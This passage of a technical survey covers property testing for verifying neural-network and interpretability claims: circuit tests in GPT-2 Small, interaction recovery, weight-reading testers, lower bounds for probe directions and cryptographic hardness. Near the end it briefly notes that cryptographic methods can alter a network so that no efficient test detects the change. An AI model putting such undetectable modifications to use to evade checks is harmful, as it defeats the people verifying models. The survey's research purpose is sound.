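| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction: continuing a repeated phrase | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring: next variable name in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
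| Greater-than: ending a war in a later year than it began | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Only the two circuits from GPT-2 Small, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

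A circuit's result on the equivalence test is weak evidence of its distance from the model. If the model is wrong on half of the inputs and the circuit is right on exactly that half, the circuit would pass, although it disagrees with the model on every input. A circuit that gives the same answers as the model but with half the margin would fail on a task the model always gets right. The equivalence and independence tests also assume that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass more easily when there are too few samples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

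They also used two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. At their settings, a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any connection in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed.

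When activations were replaced with ones from altered sentences, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen when activations were replaced with zeros. The measured damage therefore depends partly on the choice of replacement, and heavy damage from knocking out a circuit doesn't by itself show that the circuit is the right one.

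### Recovering the interactions

A researcher can also try to learn h instead of testing whether it is a junta. Let f(S) be a numerical score, such as accuracy, when the components in S are ablated. As in the analysis of the linearity test, f is a weighted sum of parities of the switches. Each parity that involves several switches describes an interaction among them. The sum has 2^n possible terms, but if only a few are large, a modest number of ablations can be enough to find them.

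An algorithm called SPEX does this with methods from signal processing. It needs about 20,000 runs for 100 variables and interactions of up to five, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many. The new method queries the model on random patterns, fits a set of decision trees to the results, and reads the parities off the trees. This works because large interactions in language models tend to come with large interactions among their subsets, and trees find such a hierarchy easily. In the paper's experiments on masking parts of the input, about 200 terms were enough for a good fit. The trees do badly on functions with a few large interactions that lack this hierarchy.

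They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about US history. They ablated random sets of heads within three consecutive layers and left the other 29 layers intact, so that ablating heads uniformly at random was less likely to destroy the behaviour. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to remove. The pruned models were more accurate than models pruned using a formula without interactions or using the best of 5,000 random sets. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that heads in early layers contributed largely independently, while in later layers most of the contribution came from interactions between heads in the same layer.

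A fitted formula can also support a junta claim. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in f that the formula explains on new random patterns. Suppose f takes only the values 0 and 1, and we round the formula's predictions to the nearer one. A rounded prediction is wrong only if the squared error was at least ¼. The variance of f is at most ¼, so the share of wrong predictions is at most

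4 × (1 − R²) × ¼ = 1 − R²

If the formula uses only k heads and has an R² of 0.95, then f is within 5% of a k-junta under the distribution that produced the patterns. This follows directly from the definitions and is not a published result about circuits.

Parities are an inefficient way to describe a circuit in which every part is necessary. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that the AND of d variables has 2^d parity terms, so a circuit with 26 necessary heads has about 67 million. The *Möbius transform* writes f as a weighted sum of ANDs, so the same circuit has only one term. *Learning to Understand* (2024) found that a few thousand of these terms, out of about a million possible, gave a nearly perfect fit for functions of about 20 variables.

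The algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues finds the terms by repeatedly splitting them into smaller groups. When every component is on, f is the sum of all the weights. Switching off a group of components removes every term that involves any of them, so f drops by the total weight of those terms. If the drop is zero, the algorithm discards them all. Otherwise it keeps splitting them until it isolates each one. For s terms of at most d components each, the number of queries is proportional to s × d × log(n/d), which is close to the minimum. For ten terms of up to five heads each, out of 144 heads, that is about 240 queries before constant factors.

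The method hasn't been tried on language models, and it assumes that f is exactly sparse and free of noise. It also assumes that weights never cancel, which fails for the simplest kind of backup. Suppose the behaviour survives if either head a or head b is running. With a and b equal to 1 when the heads are on,

f = a + b − ab

Switching off a alone changes nothing, because the weights of a and ab cancel. The algorithm would discard both terms and identify only b as important. Blais's tester can find both heads, because some of its random patterns switch off a when b is already off.

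## Testing from the weights

Every test so far runs the network, either on ordinary inputs or under interventions. Czumaj and Sohler began the study of tests that read some of the weights instead. They showed that for a few very simple functions, the number of weights the tester must read doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### The network and its distance from a function

Their basic network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, a single hidden layer of m nodes, and one output. Every input has a connection to every hidden node, and every hidden node has one to the output. All the weights lie between −1 and 1. A hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output node then adds up the weighted results:

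value(x) = Σ_j w_j × max(0, Σ_i a_ij x_i)

Here a_ij is the weight from input i to hidden node j, and w_j is the weight from that node to the output. The network outputs 1 if the value is positive and 0 otherwise. Each query reads one weight.

The main target is the zero function, which outputs 0 on every input. For example, the claim might be that an alarm never goes off.

A network is *(ε, δ)-close* to a function if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can produce a network that disagrees with the function on at most a fraction δ of all inputs. Otherwise it is *(ε, δ)-far*. Here δ measures the distance between functions, and Czumaj and Sohler use λ for the failure probability. They use two distances because the relation between weights and functions is so complicated that they see little hope of results with ε alone.

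This guarantee is weaker in one respect than that of a test that runs the network on random inputs. Such a test must reject any network that is wrong on more than a fraction δ of inputs, but a weight tester may accept that network if changing a few of its weights would correct it.

### Sampling a small subnetwork

Deciding exactly whether a network computes the zero function is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Three hidden nodes are enough to make the problem hard. The proof starts from the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the list has an even total W, since an odd total can't be split equally. Each number gets an input that says whether it belongs to the first group, and one extra input switches the comparison on. Two hidden nodes measure how far the first group's sum S is from half the total,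 and the third supplies a small positive amount. With the extra input on, the value is

1/W − |S/W − ½|

This is positive only if S equals W/2, because otherwise S differs from W/2 by at least 1. With the extra input off, the value is never positive. The network therefore computes the zero function exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

The tester avoids this difficulty by looking at a small part of the network:

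1. Choose s inputs and t hidden nodes at random.
2. Read the weights between them, and the t weights from those hidden nodes to the output. Ignore the rest of the network.
3. Multiply the small network's value by nm/(st) to make up for the missing nodes, and subtract a bias of εnm/16.
4. Try all 2^s inputs to the small network. Reject if any of them gives a positive result, and accept otherwise.

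The number of weights is proportional to

ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶

This formula doesn't contain n, m or δ, and the guarantee holds for any δ down to e^(−n/16), which is below 10^−27 for a network with 1,000 inputs. A version of the tester with the opposite bias works for the OR function, which outputs 1 unless every input is 0. OR is as close as these networks can get to always outputting 1, because an input of all zeros gives a value of zero.

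### Why a small part is enough

The first half of the proof shows that the tester rejects a far network. It first shows that such a network has at least one input with a value above εnm/8, where nm is the largest value possible. If it had none, changing a share ε of the weights would make the value zero or negative on nearly all inputs, which contradicts the assumption that the network is far. The change applies to a share ε of all hidden nodes, chosen from those with positive output weights. Their output weights become −1, and all the weights into them become 1. These nodes used to raise the value or leave it unchanged, but each now lowers it by the number of ones in the input. Almost every random input has more than n/4 ones, so the value falls by at least εnm/8 and is no longer positive. If too few hidden nodes have positive output weights, setting those weights to zero makes the value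 zero or negative on every input.

By Hoeffding's inequality, randomly sampling hidden nodes and inputs estimates the value of any one of these high-value inputs to within εnm/16, with probability at least 1 − λ. When it does, the estimate is still above εnm/16 and exceeds the bias, so the tester rejects.

The second half shows that the tester accepts a network that computes the zero function. This is harder, because the small network must stay below the bias on all 2^s inputs at once. Any input to the small network is also an input to the full one, with zeros at the positions outside the sample, and the full network's value on it is not positive. Mistakes can therefore come only from sampling the hidden nodes, not from sampling the input positions. For a single input, the probability that sampling the hidden nodes causes an error larger than the bias shrinks exponentially in ε²t. If t is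 about s/ε², this probability is small enough to cover all 2^s inputs together. Since s is about 1/ε², t is about 1/ε⁴, and their product gives the ε⁶ in the formula.

Without the bias, a small sampling error would make the tester reject a correct network whose values are only just below zero.

### What the constants do

With ε and λ both at 10%, the formula gives about 2 × 10^7 weights, a sixth of the 124 million in GPT-2 Small, but it omits the constant factors. With those included, the published tester samples about 480 million inputs and 49 trillion hidden nodes, and reads 2 × 10^22 weights. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to reduce the constants, but even the smallest samples that satisfy the conditions in their proof are about 6 million inputs and 200 billion hidden nodes, which means reading 10^18 weights.

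The computation in step 4 is a bigger problem, because trying every input to the small network takes 2^s evaluations, and a cleverer method would still have to solve a smaller case of the same NP-hard problem. The theory treats this amount of computation as a constant because it doesn't grow with the full network. In *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025) point out that property testing research has concentrated on the number of queries, and that relatively little is known about how much computation testers need.

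A related tester avoids the exhaustive search. It checks the claim that a network outputs 1 whenever a known rule does, for example that an alarm goes off in every situation on a list of dangerous ones. The tester draws random inputs, in a number proportional to 1/δ, and uses a sampled subnetwork to estimate the network's value on each. It rejects the claim if, on any of these inputs, the rule gives 1 and the estimate is clearly negative. The number of queries is proportional to 1/(δε⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors. With δ at 1% and the other two parameters at 10%, the published sample sizes come to about 600 billion weights. If the claim allows several possible rules, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. This is the paper's most useful kind of claim for someone checking a mechanism, because the rule can be complicated. But the test only rules out missed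 alarms, so a network that sounds the alarm on every non-zero input would pass.

### Errors that random runs miss

Reading weights can expose a fault that random inputs almost never trigger. Czumaj and Sohler built a network that shows this. With 300,000 inputs and as many hidden nodes, one group of 10,000 inputs pushes the value up through its own 10,000 hidden nodes, and a second group of 20,000 inputs pushes it down through another 20,000. The other inputs have no effect. Each input acts through all the hidden nodes of its group, so an input in the second group counts twice as much as one in the first. The network therefore answers 1 only if the first group has more than twice as many ones as the second, which almost never happens with random inputs.

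In a random input, about half of each group is on, so the first group has about 5,000 ones and the second about 10,000. The chance that the network outputs 1 is below 10^−500 and falls exponentially in n, so no feasible number of random runs would find such an output. But the network is still far from the zero function when δ is small enough, because on some inputs the first group exceeds the second by so much that changing a share ε of the weights can't reverse the result. The weight tester must therefore reject the network, and the number of weights it reads doesn't grow with n.

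The comparison makes the weight tester look more efficient than it is. For this construction, the theorem requires ε to be below 1/65,536. At that ε, the formula gives more than 10^31 weight queries, even before constants are included, while reading every weight in the example network would take only 9 × 10^10.

The construction also defeats only tests on uniformly random inputs. If a tester switches on one randomly chosen input and leaves the rest at zero, the network outputs 1 whenever that input belongs to the first group, which happens one time in 30. About 90 such runs have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The paper does not mention this shortcut, but it follows directly from the construction. A tester who can choose the inputs should therefore try unusual inputs, such as very sparse ones, before concluding that only the weights can reveal a fault.

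A fault this rare doesn't matter when inputs are drawn uniformly at random, and a tester that runs the network is allowed to accept. It matters if an attacker can choose the input, or if inputs in use are much sparser than random ones.

### Unknown input distributions

Inputs in practice are rarely uniform, so a distribution-free tester would be more useful. In Czumaj and Sohler's version, δ measures disagreement under an unknown distribution. The tester can draw samples from this distribution, but each bit it reads from a sample counts as a query. They proved that even for the zero function, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n^(1−1/k) for every constant k greater than 1.

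In the simplest case, k = 2, the proof uses two kinds of random network that look alike in small samples. Both have n hidden nodes, and all their first-layer weights are +1 or −1. Half of the hidden nodes have an output weight of +1 and raise the value, and the other half have −1 and lower it.

In the first kind, a weight into a raising node is +1 with probability ½, and a weight into a lowering node is +1 with probability 17/32. On an input with exactly two ones, a raising node receives a total of 2 with probability ¼ and otherwise contributes nothing, so it adds 0.5 on average. A lowering node subtracts about 0.56 on average. With high probability, the lowering nodes subtract more than the raising nodes add on every non-zero input, so the network computes the zero function.

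The second kind of network groups its inputs into random pairs and gives both members of a pair the same weight into each raising node, still +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both members are on, a raising node gets a total of 2 half of the time and adds 1 on average. This is more than the 0.56 that a lowering node subtracts, so the network outputs 1. The input distribution switches on one random pair at a time, so with high probability the network differs from the zero function on every input that can occur. Making it output 0 on one pair takes a number of changes proportional to n, and there are n/2 pairs, so the network is far from the zero function.

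The tester can't distinguish the two kinds until it has read weights from both members of some pair, because any set of weights from at most one member of each pair has the same distribution in both kinds. By the birthday paradox, a tester that reads weights from random inputs needs about √n inputs before it is likely to find a pair. The samples hardly help, because each has only two ones among n bits, and the tester would have to find them by reading one bit at a time.

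For larger k, the proof replaces the pairs with groups of k inputs. Within a group, any k − 1 weights into a raising node look independent, but together they determine the remaining one. The tester has to find a complete group, which takes about n^(1−1/k) queries. With a million inputs, this is 1,000 queries for k = 2 and about 250,000 for k = 10, ignoring constant factors. The number of queries must therefore grow with the network's size, but such a network has about 10^12 weights, so reading a small fraction of them could still be enough.

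Running the second kind of network on one sample from its distribution is enough to refute the claim, because every such input gives the answer 1. The lower bound applies because the tester can only read individual weights and bits, whereas a full run uses all of them. The two constructions give anyone who can both run a network and read its weights a reason to do both. Random runs show how the network behaves on inputs that occur, and the weights can reveal behaviour on inputs the sample is unlikely to contain.

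### Proof of an error

The tester for the zero function has two-sided error. A tester with one-sided error needs a number of queries at least proportional to m, so its query count grows with the network's size.

A tester with one-sided error can reject only if the weights it has read prove that the network is wrong. If it has read m/4 weights, then it has seen no weights for at least three quarters of the hidden nodes. An adversary could set the output weights of those nodes to −1 and the weights into them to +1, so that together these nodes lower the value by at least 3m/4 for every input that is on. The adversary can set the other unread weights so that they never raise the value, and the weights already read can raise it by at most m/4 in total. The completed network computes the zero function, so the tester isn't allowed to reject.

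Czumaj and Sohler also give a tester that nearly matches this bound. It samples a number of inputs proportional to ln(m/λ)/ε² and reads all the weights from those inputs to the hidden layer and all the output weights. If some setting of the sampled inputs makes the value positive, the same setting with zeros elsewhere makes the full network output 1. So whenever the tester rejects, it can provide an input that anyone can check by running the network.

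### Almost every claim is nearly true

Distance in weights can be surprisingly coarse. Czumaj and Sohler proved that every network of their basic type is (ε, δ)-close to the zero function or to OR, provided that ε is at least 1/m and at least

2√(ln(2/δ)/n)

With 10,000 inputs and δ at 1%, this is 4.6%, so changing less than 5% of the weights is always enough to make the network give almost the same answer everywhere.

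In the proof, flipping one of the n inputs changes the value by at most m, so on random inputs the value usually stays within a few multiples of m√n of its average. Changing a share ε of the weights can move that average by εnm/2, which is much larger than m√n when n is large. The change pushes nearly all the values above zero if the average is positive, and below zero otherwise.

For example, suppose a network with 10,000 inputs correctly reports whether the first 5,000 contain more ones than the rest. Half of its hidden nodes count the ones in the first half of the input and raise the value, and the other half count the ones in the second half and lower it. If we take 1% of the hidden nodes, all of which raise the value, and make them count the ones in the whole input and lower the value instead, the network answers 0 on more than 99% of random inputs. By this measure, a network that is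 always correct is close to one that almost never answers 1.

The zero tester would still reject this network, because it looks for any input with a high value, and an input with ones only in the first half has a value of nm/4. For other properties, the theorem makes testing trivial. A function is monotone if switching an input on never changes the answer from 1 to 0. The zero function and OR are both monotone, so at this ε and δ every network is close to a monotone one, and a tester can accept without reading anything. Both functions also depend only on the number of ones in the input, so a tester for that property can accept every network too. The comparison network has neither property, yet both testers would accept it. For smaller values of ε, the theorem no longer applies, and the tester reads the whole network.

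Large models have a similar problem. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit hold about 4% of GPT-2 Small's weights, so if we measured distance over the whole model and set ε to 5%, we could rewrite every weight in the circuit and stay within ε. Measuring each layer separately, as Czumaj and Sohler do, is stricter for layers that contain many of the heads. But a useful distance for circuits would still have to count changes as a share of the circuit rather than of the network.

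### More layers and more outputs

The same approach works for networks with several hidden layers, but the number of queries rises steeply with depth. The proof again changes a small share of the nodes, ε/2 in each hidden layer, to push the value down, while the rest of the network behaves almost as before. The effect of these changes shrinks at each layer, so with ℓ hidden layers it is about (ε/2)^ℓ of the largest possible value. The tester must estimate values precisely enough to detect an effect that small.

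When a network has several outputs, the target is one fixed pattern of answers for every non-zero input. If the network is far from that pattern, more than a fraction ε/2 of its outputs are far from their own targets, though by a smaller distance. The tester can therefore check a few randomly chosen outputs one at a time.

| Claim | Weights to read, before constants | With ε = λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
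| Zero function, one hidden layer | ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶ | 2 × 10^7 |
| Fixed pattern of several outputs, one hidden layer | ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Zero function, two hidden layers | ln⁴(1/(ελ)) / ε^16 | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| Fixed pattern of several outputs, two hidden layers | ln⁴(1/(ελ)) / ε^33 | 4.5 × 10^35 |

The layers must also be very wide. For a network with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, the theorem requires about 13 billion nodes per layer when ε is 10% and δ is 1%. For comparison, GPT-2 Small passes 768 numbers between its layers.

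### From the zero function to two equal networks

Testing for the zero function is more useful than it looks, because it is closely related to testing whether two networks agree. Let F(x) and G(x) be the output values of two networks on the same input. The combination

ReLU(F − G) + ReLU(G − F)

equals |F − G|, so it is zero on every input exactly when the two networks always have the same value. One can build this combination as a single network by placing the two side by side and adding a layer that compares them. If G were a network compiled from a proposed algorithm, a zero test of the combined network would check whether F computes the same function as the algorithm.

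Czumaj and Sohler mention this link as a reason to study the zero function, but their theorems don't yet give a practical equality test. The comparison layer has only two nodes, while the theorem for two hidden layers requires wide layers. Copying those nodes many times might solve this, but it would also change what a share ε of the weights means. A guarantee about edits to the combined network would also be hard to interpret, since some edits would change the algorithm's half instead of the trained network. Two networks that always give the same answers but have different output values would count as unequal.

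Even a working equality test would not verify a claim about a mechanism, because although it reads the weights, it checks only which function the network computes, not how. Testing the mechanism requires a property defined in terms of the network's internals. The simplest example is the claim that one component has no direct connection to another, which means that a certain block of weights is all zeros. If more than 1% of those weights were not zero, reading 300 of them at random would reject the claim with at least 95% probability. This test uses only the all-zeros tester, and it makes sense mainly for sparse models, because ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

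### The distance to transformers

These theorems don't cover several features of transformers. Attention multiplies activations by one another, and rescaling steps divide them by their overall size, so a transformer doesn't just pass weighted sums through ReLUs. Its inputs are token sequences, not independent random bits, which brings back the problem of unknown distributions. Czumaj and Sohler list real-valued inputs, juntas and tolerant testing among the open questions even for their simple networks.

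The proofs also depend on a network's behaviour being spread over many weights. A far network must have an input with a value above εnm/8, so a sizeable share of all its connections push in the same direction, and a random sample of nodes will show the same push. In a trained model, a behaviour may depend on a few components, such as 26 particular heads, and a small random subnetwork would usually miss them.

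Saving queries also matters less when the tester can read the weights than when it can only run the network. Anyone who can read one weight of an open model can usually read all of them, and an ordinary run already uses nearly every weight. Formal verifiers also read every weight, and most of their computation, as in the tester's fourth step, goes into reasoning about all the inputs at once.

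## Claims that no small test can settle

One good tester is enough to show that a claim is testable. Showing that no small test exists is harder, because the proof has to rule out every small test, including those that choose each query based on earlier answers.

### Ruling out every tester at once

The standard tool is Yao's principle, named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Instead of finding a separate bad case for each tester, one finds a single random supply of functions on which every tester with few queries does badly. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques*, gives the argument:

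1. A randomised tester tosses some coins and then follows a fixed rule, so it is a random choice among deterministic testers.
2. Suppose it gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every function that has the property or is far from it. Then it is also right at least 2/3 of the time when we draw such a function at random, from any distribution we like.
3. If the average over the coin tosses is at least 2/3, at least one of the deterministic testers does that well on the same random functions.
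4. So if every deterministic tester with q queries is wrong more than a third of the time on some distribution, no randomised tester with q queries works either.

The usual distribution is a fair coin toss between two kinds of function, one with the property and one far from it. If a tester accepts the first kind with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₀, it is wrong with probability

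½(1 − p₁) + ½p₀ = ½ − ½(p₁ − p₀)

This is more than 1/3 whenever p₁ − p₀ is less than 1/3. So it is enough to find two kinds of function that look almost the same after only q queries. Czumaj and Sohler do this with two kinds of random network, for testers that read weights.

Exact equality is the simplest case. The claim is that a network computes a known function X on all N possible inputs, and the tester must reject a network that is wrong on even one. Let the first kind of function be X itself, and the second be X with its output changed on one input chosen at random. A deterministic tester run on X queries some set of q inputs. On the altered function, it gets the same answers, so it makes the same queries and reaches the same verdict, unless the altered input is one of those q, which happens with probability q/N. So p₁ − p₀ is at most q/N, and the tester needs at least N/3 queries.

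For the circuit that compares two numbers, that means checking at least 2,700 of the 8,100 pairs. A tester that may err only 5% of the time in either direction must check at least 90% of them, or 7,290 pairs. If the claim also covers the 530 billion combinations of pairs and swaps, the tester must check at least 477 billion. These figures agree with Fischer's minimum of 1/(3ε) queries, because a single wrong answer among N inputs is a distance of ε = 1/N.

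A network whose inputs are strings of bits can be wrong on exactly one of them, because one extra neuron can recognise that string and reverse the answer. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, so running the model can't establish that it *never* does something on such texts.

The bound doesn't apply if a known property of the function rules out isolated errors. For example, two different linear functions of n bits disagree on half of all inputs, so if we know that a component is linear, five random runs are enough to check with 95% confidence that it is exactly the linear function we claim. For a trained network, we would have to get this kind of knowledge from its weights.

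### When being far away does not help

Exact equality is hard to test because the bad function is so close to the good one. Some properties are hard to test even when the bad functions are far from the good ones, and Goldreich's example is a *linear code*. Suppose there are n/2 hidden bits and n output bits, and each output is the parity of a known set of hidden bits. A string of n bits has the property if some setting of the hidden bits produces it. Suppose also that the sets are chosen so that any 5% of the outputs are independent of one another when the hidden bits are random.

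The first kind of string comes from random hidden bits, and the second is n coin tosses. If a tester reads at most 5% of the bits, the bits it reads are independent coin tosses in both cases, so p₁ − p₀ is exactly zero. Yet the second kind is almost always more than 10% away from the property. The code has at most 2^(0.5n) members, and each has about 2^(0.47n) strings within 10% of it, so together they cover at most 2^(0.97n) of the 2^n strings. When n is 1,000, that is less than one string in a billion.

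The value tables of linear functions also form a linear code, but one with very short relations. The linearity test works because f(x), f(y) and f(x + y) constrain each other. In the hard code, no group of fewer than 5% of the outputs has any relation to check. Before testing a claim about a mechanism, it therefore helps to check whether the claim implies a relation among a few outputs.

### Probe directions on natural prompts

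Researchers often train a *probe* on a layer's activations. A probe usually compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, and the weights are the probe's direction. Suppose a researcher claims that a probe direction determines whether a model answers "yes" or "no". If the researcher names the direction and the threshold, the claim is fully specified, and 300 new prompts are enough to detect an error rate of 1%.

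The claim that *some* direction in the layer works is much more expensive. It says that the answer is a halfspace of the n activations, and natural prompts are random samples from a distribution that nobody can write down. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, proved in August that a tester then needs a number of samples proportional to

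(n + log(1/δ)) / ε

For the 768 activations between GPT-2 Small's layers, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the test needs about 77,000 prompts before constant factors. Learning a good direction takes the same number, up to a constant factor, so testing first doesn't save prompts.

The best tester collects prompts with the model's answers, looks for a direction and threshold that fit them all, and rejects if none exist. A rejection is conclusive, and Kirchberger's theorem implies that at most n + 2 of the prompts are needed to prove it. A perfect fit on too few prompts is not evidence for the claim, because a halfspace can produce any labelling of n + 1 points in general position. In GPT-2 Small, where n = 768, some direction and threshold would normally fit 769 prompts perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

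The lower bound uses Yao's method with a "lock and key", a construction that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proposed and the researchers had not expected. Each sample is made as follows:

1. Draw n random values x, each +1 or −1. The secret key is a list of n weights a, drawn once for all samples from a wide range.
2. Toss a coin for b, which is +1 or −1. Calculate the weighted sum a·x, round it down, add b, and attach the result to x in binary.
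3. In the first kind of data, label the sample b. In the second kind, label it with a new coin toss that has nothing to do with b.

Anyone who has the key can recover b by subtracting a·x from the attached number. If a·x is 37.4 and b is +1, the attached number is 38 and the difference is 0.6. If b is −1, the attached number is 36 and the difference is −1.4. The sign of the difference always equals b, so a halfspace labels the first kind of data perfectly. No halfspace does much better than chance on the second kind.

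Without the key, a tester that sees 38 can't distinguish 37 + 1 from 39 − 1. Each sample gives only one equation in n unknown weights. With far fewer than n samples, for each key that fits the data as the first kind, a slightly different key fits the same data as the second kind. The keys differ by a tiny amount compared with their range, so the two explanations are almost equally likely. To get the factor 1/ε, the proof puts this data on a fraction ε of the samples and makes all the others identical.

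### What VC dimension adds

Blais and colleagues had already proved a slightly weaker bound for halfspaces, about n/log n at a fixed ε, by a method that also applies to many other kinds of rule. The method uses the *VC dimension* of a class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces, it is n + 1. The number of samples needed to learn a function from a class grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension.

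A large VC dimension doesn't always make testing hard. The class of n-bit functions that output 1 whenever the first bit is 1 has VC dimension 2^(n−1), because its members can do anything on the other half of the inputs. But a tester only has to look for an input whose first bit is 1 and whose output is 0, which takes about 1/ε samples.

Blais and colleagues therefore also require that, within some large set of points, the class can label *every* group of about d points in every possible way, where d is the VC dimension on that set. Suppose each label is a coin toss. If the inputs come from only d of these points, some function in the class fits the labels exactly. If they come from 5d points, the class can produce at most about 13.6^d of the 32^d possible labellings, so random labels are almost certainly far from all of them. A tester for the class must therefore distinguish a distribution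 on d points from one on 5d points, which is known to take about d/log d samples.

The method gives lower bounds of about k/log k samples for decision trees of size k, and about nk/log(nk) for rules that combine k halfspaces with "and". For a probe that may also use products of two activations, the VC dimension at GPT-2 Small's width is about 296,000. Juntas and monotone functions are exceptions because they can be tested with fewer samples, equal to the VC dimension raised to a power less than 1.

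The missing factor of log n mattered because some classes, such as functions that output 1 on at most k inputs, can be tested with fewer samples than learning takes, by that same factor. The August result rules out a similar gap for halfspaces.

These bounds are for the worst-case distribution, and real activations may be much easier to test. If the activations lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the obvious tester needs only about d/ε samples, and it doesn't have to know the subspace in advance. But the bounds rule out a general shortcut, so the sensible procedure is still to train the probe and then test it on new prompts.

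Passing that test shows that the direction predicts the output, but not that it determines the output. To test that, the experimenter can keep the activations' component along the direction from one prompt and take everything else in the layer from another. If the direction alone determines the output, the result will always match the first prompt's output. But the mixed activations may be unlike anything the layer produces in ordinary use.

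### Checking the distribution as well

An experimenter who can write activations into a layer can choose queries instead of relying on the activations that prompts produce. This hardly helps if the verdict must be right for any distribution. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a halfspace tester with this guarantee still needs roughly n queries. The halfspace tests that need fewer queries assume Gaussian inputs, and no finite number of samples can verify that activations are exactly Gaussian.

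They therefore studied a distribution-robust tester, which may abstain if the inputs aren't Gaussian. For fixed ε, it needs a number of queries proportional to n^(2/3). The tester estimates how far a point lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no" in two ways. One uses the overall direction in which the answer changes, measured on Gaussian inputs. The other adds random noise to the point and counts how often the answer stays the same, since noise rarely changes the answer far from the boundary. The two estimates agree everywhere for a halfspace, but for a function far from every halfspace they disagree by a detectable amount on average, unless many points lie very near the supposed boundary, which the tester can also check.

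At a width of 768, n^(2/3) is about 84, ignoring factors that depend on ε. But real activations are not Gaussian, so the tester could abstain every time. The test that needs only about √n Gaussian samples is even more sensitive to the input distribution. Chen and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed rises to at least n^(2/3) if the variance can differ slightly between directions, even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. Rescaling a layer's activations to look Gaussian would therefore have to be very accurate.

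Interventions avoid much of this difficulty because the experimenter chooses their distribution. For example, the claim that switching an attention head back on never destroys a behaviour means, in property-testing terms, that the function from on/off patterns to the behaviour's survival is monotone. *Testable Testing*, by Chen and colleagues, lists about √n queries for testing monotonicity when all patterns are equally likely, and a number exponential in n when the distribution is unknown. Even a tester allowed to abstain in the unknown case needs a number of queries exponential in a power of n. With 144 heads and uniform patterns, √n is only 12 before other factors.

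### Few queries, too much computation

Even a test that needs few queries can be infeasible because it takes too long to run. The tester of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses few queries to test the claim that some unspecified Boolean circuit with at most s gates computes a function of n bits. But Servedio's *Testing by implicit learning* (2010) names the running time of the tester's exhaustive search as the main drawback.

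A test can need far fewer runs than the number of steps it takes to search all the candidates. A circuit with 100 input bits and 1,000 two-input gates can be specified with about 24 bits per gate, so there are at most about 2^24,200 such circuits. By the basic bound for a claim with many candidates, about 1.7 million random runs are enough to test whether any of them matches the function, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%. Trying the circuits one by one would take more than 10^7,000 steps.

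A cleverer search can't remove this problem in general if *pseudorandom functions* exist. A small circuit with a secret key can compute such a function, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a random one, even if the algorithm chooses its queries. *How to Construct Random Functions*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, shows how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

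Suppose a tester could decide, in time polynomial in n, whether some circuit of a given polynomial size computes a function or whether every such circuit is wrong on more than a quarter of inputs.

1. Give it a pseudorandom function with a random key, and set the size limit high enough to allow that function's circuit. The function has the property, so the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
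2. Give it a truly random function. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular circuit matches it on at least three quarters of the 2^n inputs is at most e^(−2^n/8). There are far too few small circuits to make up for this, so almost every random function is far from all of them. The tester accepts with probability of little more than 1/3.
3. The tester therefore distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones in polynomial time, which contradicts their definition.

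The argument doesn't limit the number of queries, because a tester with unlimited time could search for the circuit. It also doesn't cover simpler kinds of rule. Servedio describes a test for functions that are the parity of at most s "and" terms, which replaces the exhaustive search with an efficient learning algorithm. Its number of queries and running time are both polynomial in s and 1/ε, apart from the time needed to write down the inputs. The argument shows only that no efficient test of this kind works for every function, not that trained networks compute anything like a pseudorandom function. But someone can use cryptographic methods to alter a network so that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test reveals the change.

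### Finding a circuit when the weights are known

That proof assumes the tester can only run the function. Someone with a network's weights already has a circuit for it, the whole network, and wants to know whether a much smaller part would be enough. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied such questions for multi-layer perceptrons, defining a circuit as a set of neurons. A *sufficient* circuit gives the full network's answer when the other neurons are removed.

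| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons form a sufficient circuit? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does deleting some u or fewer neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
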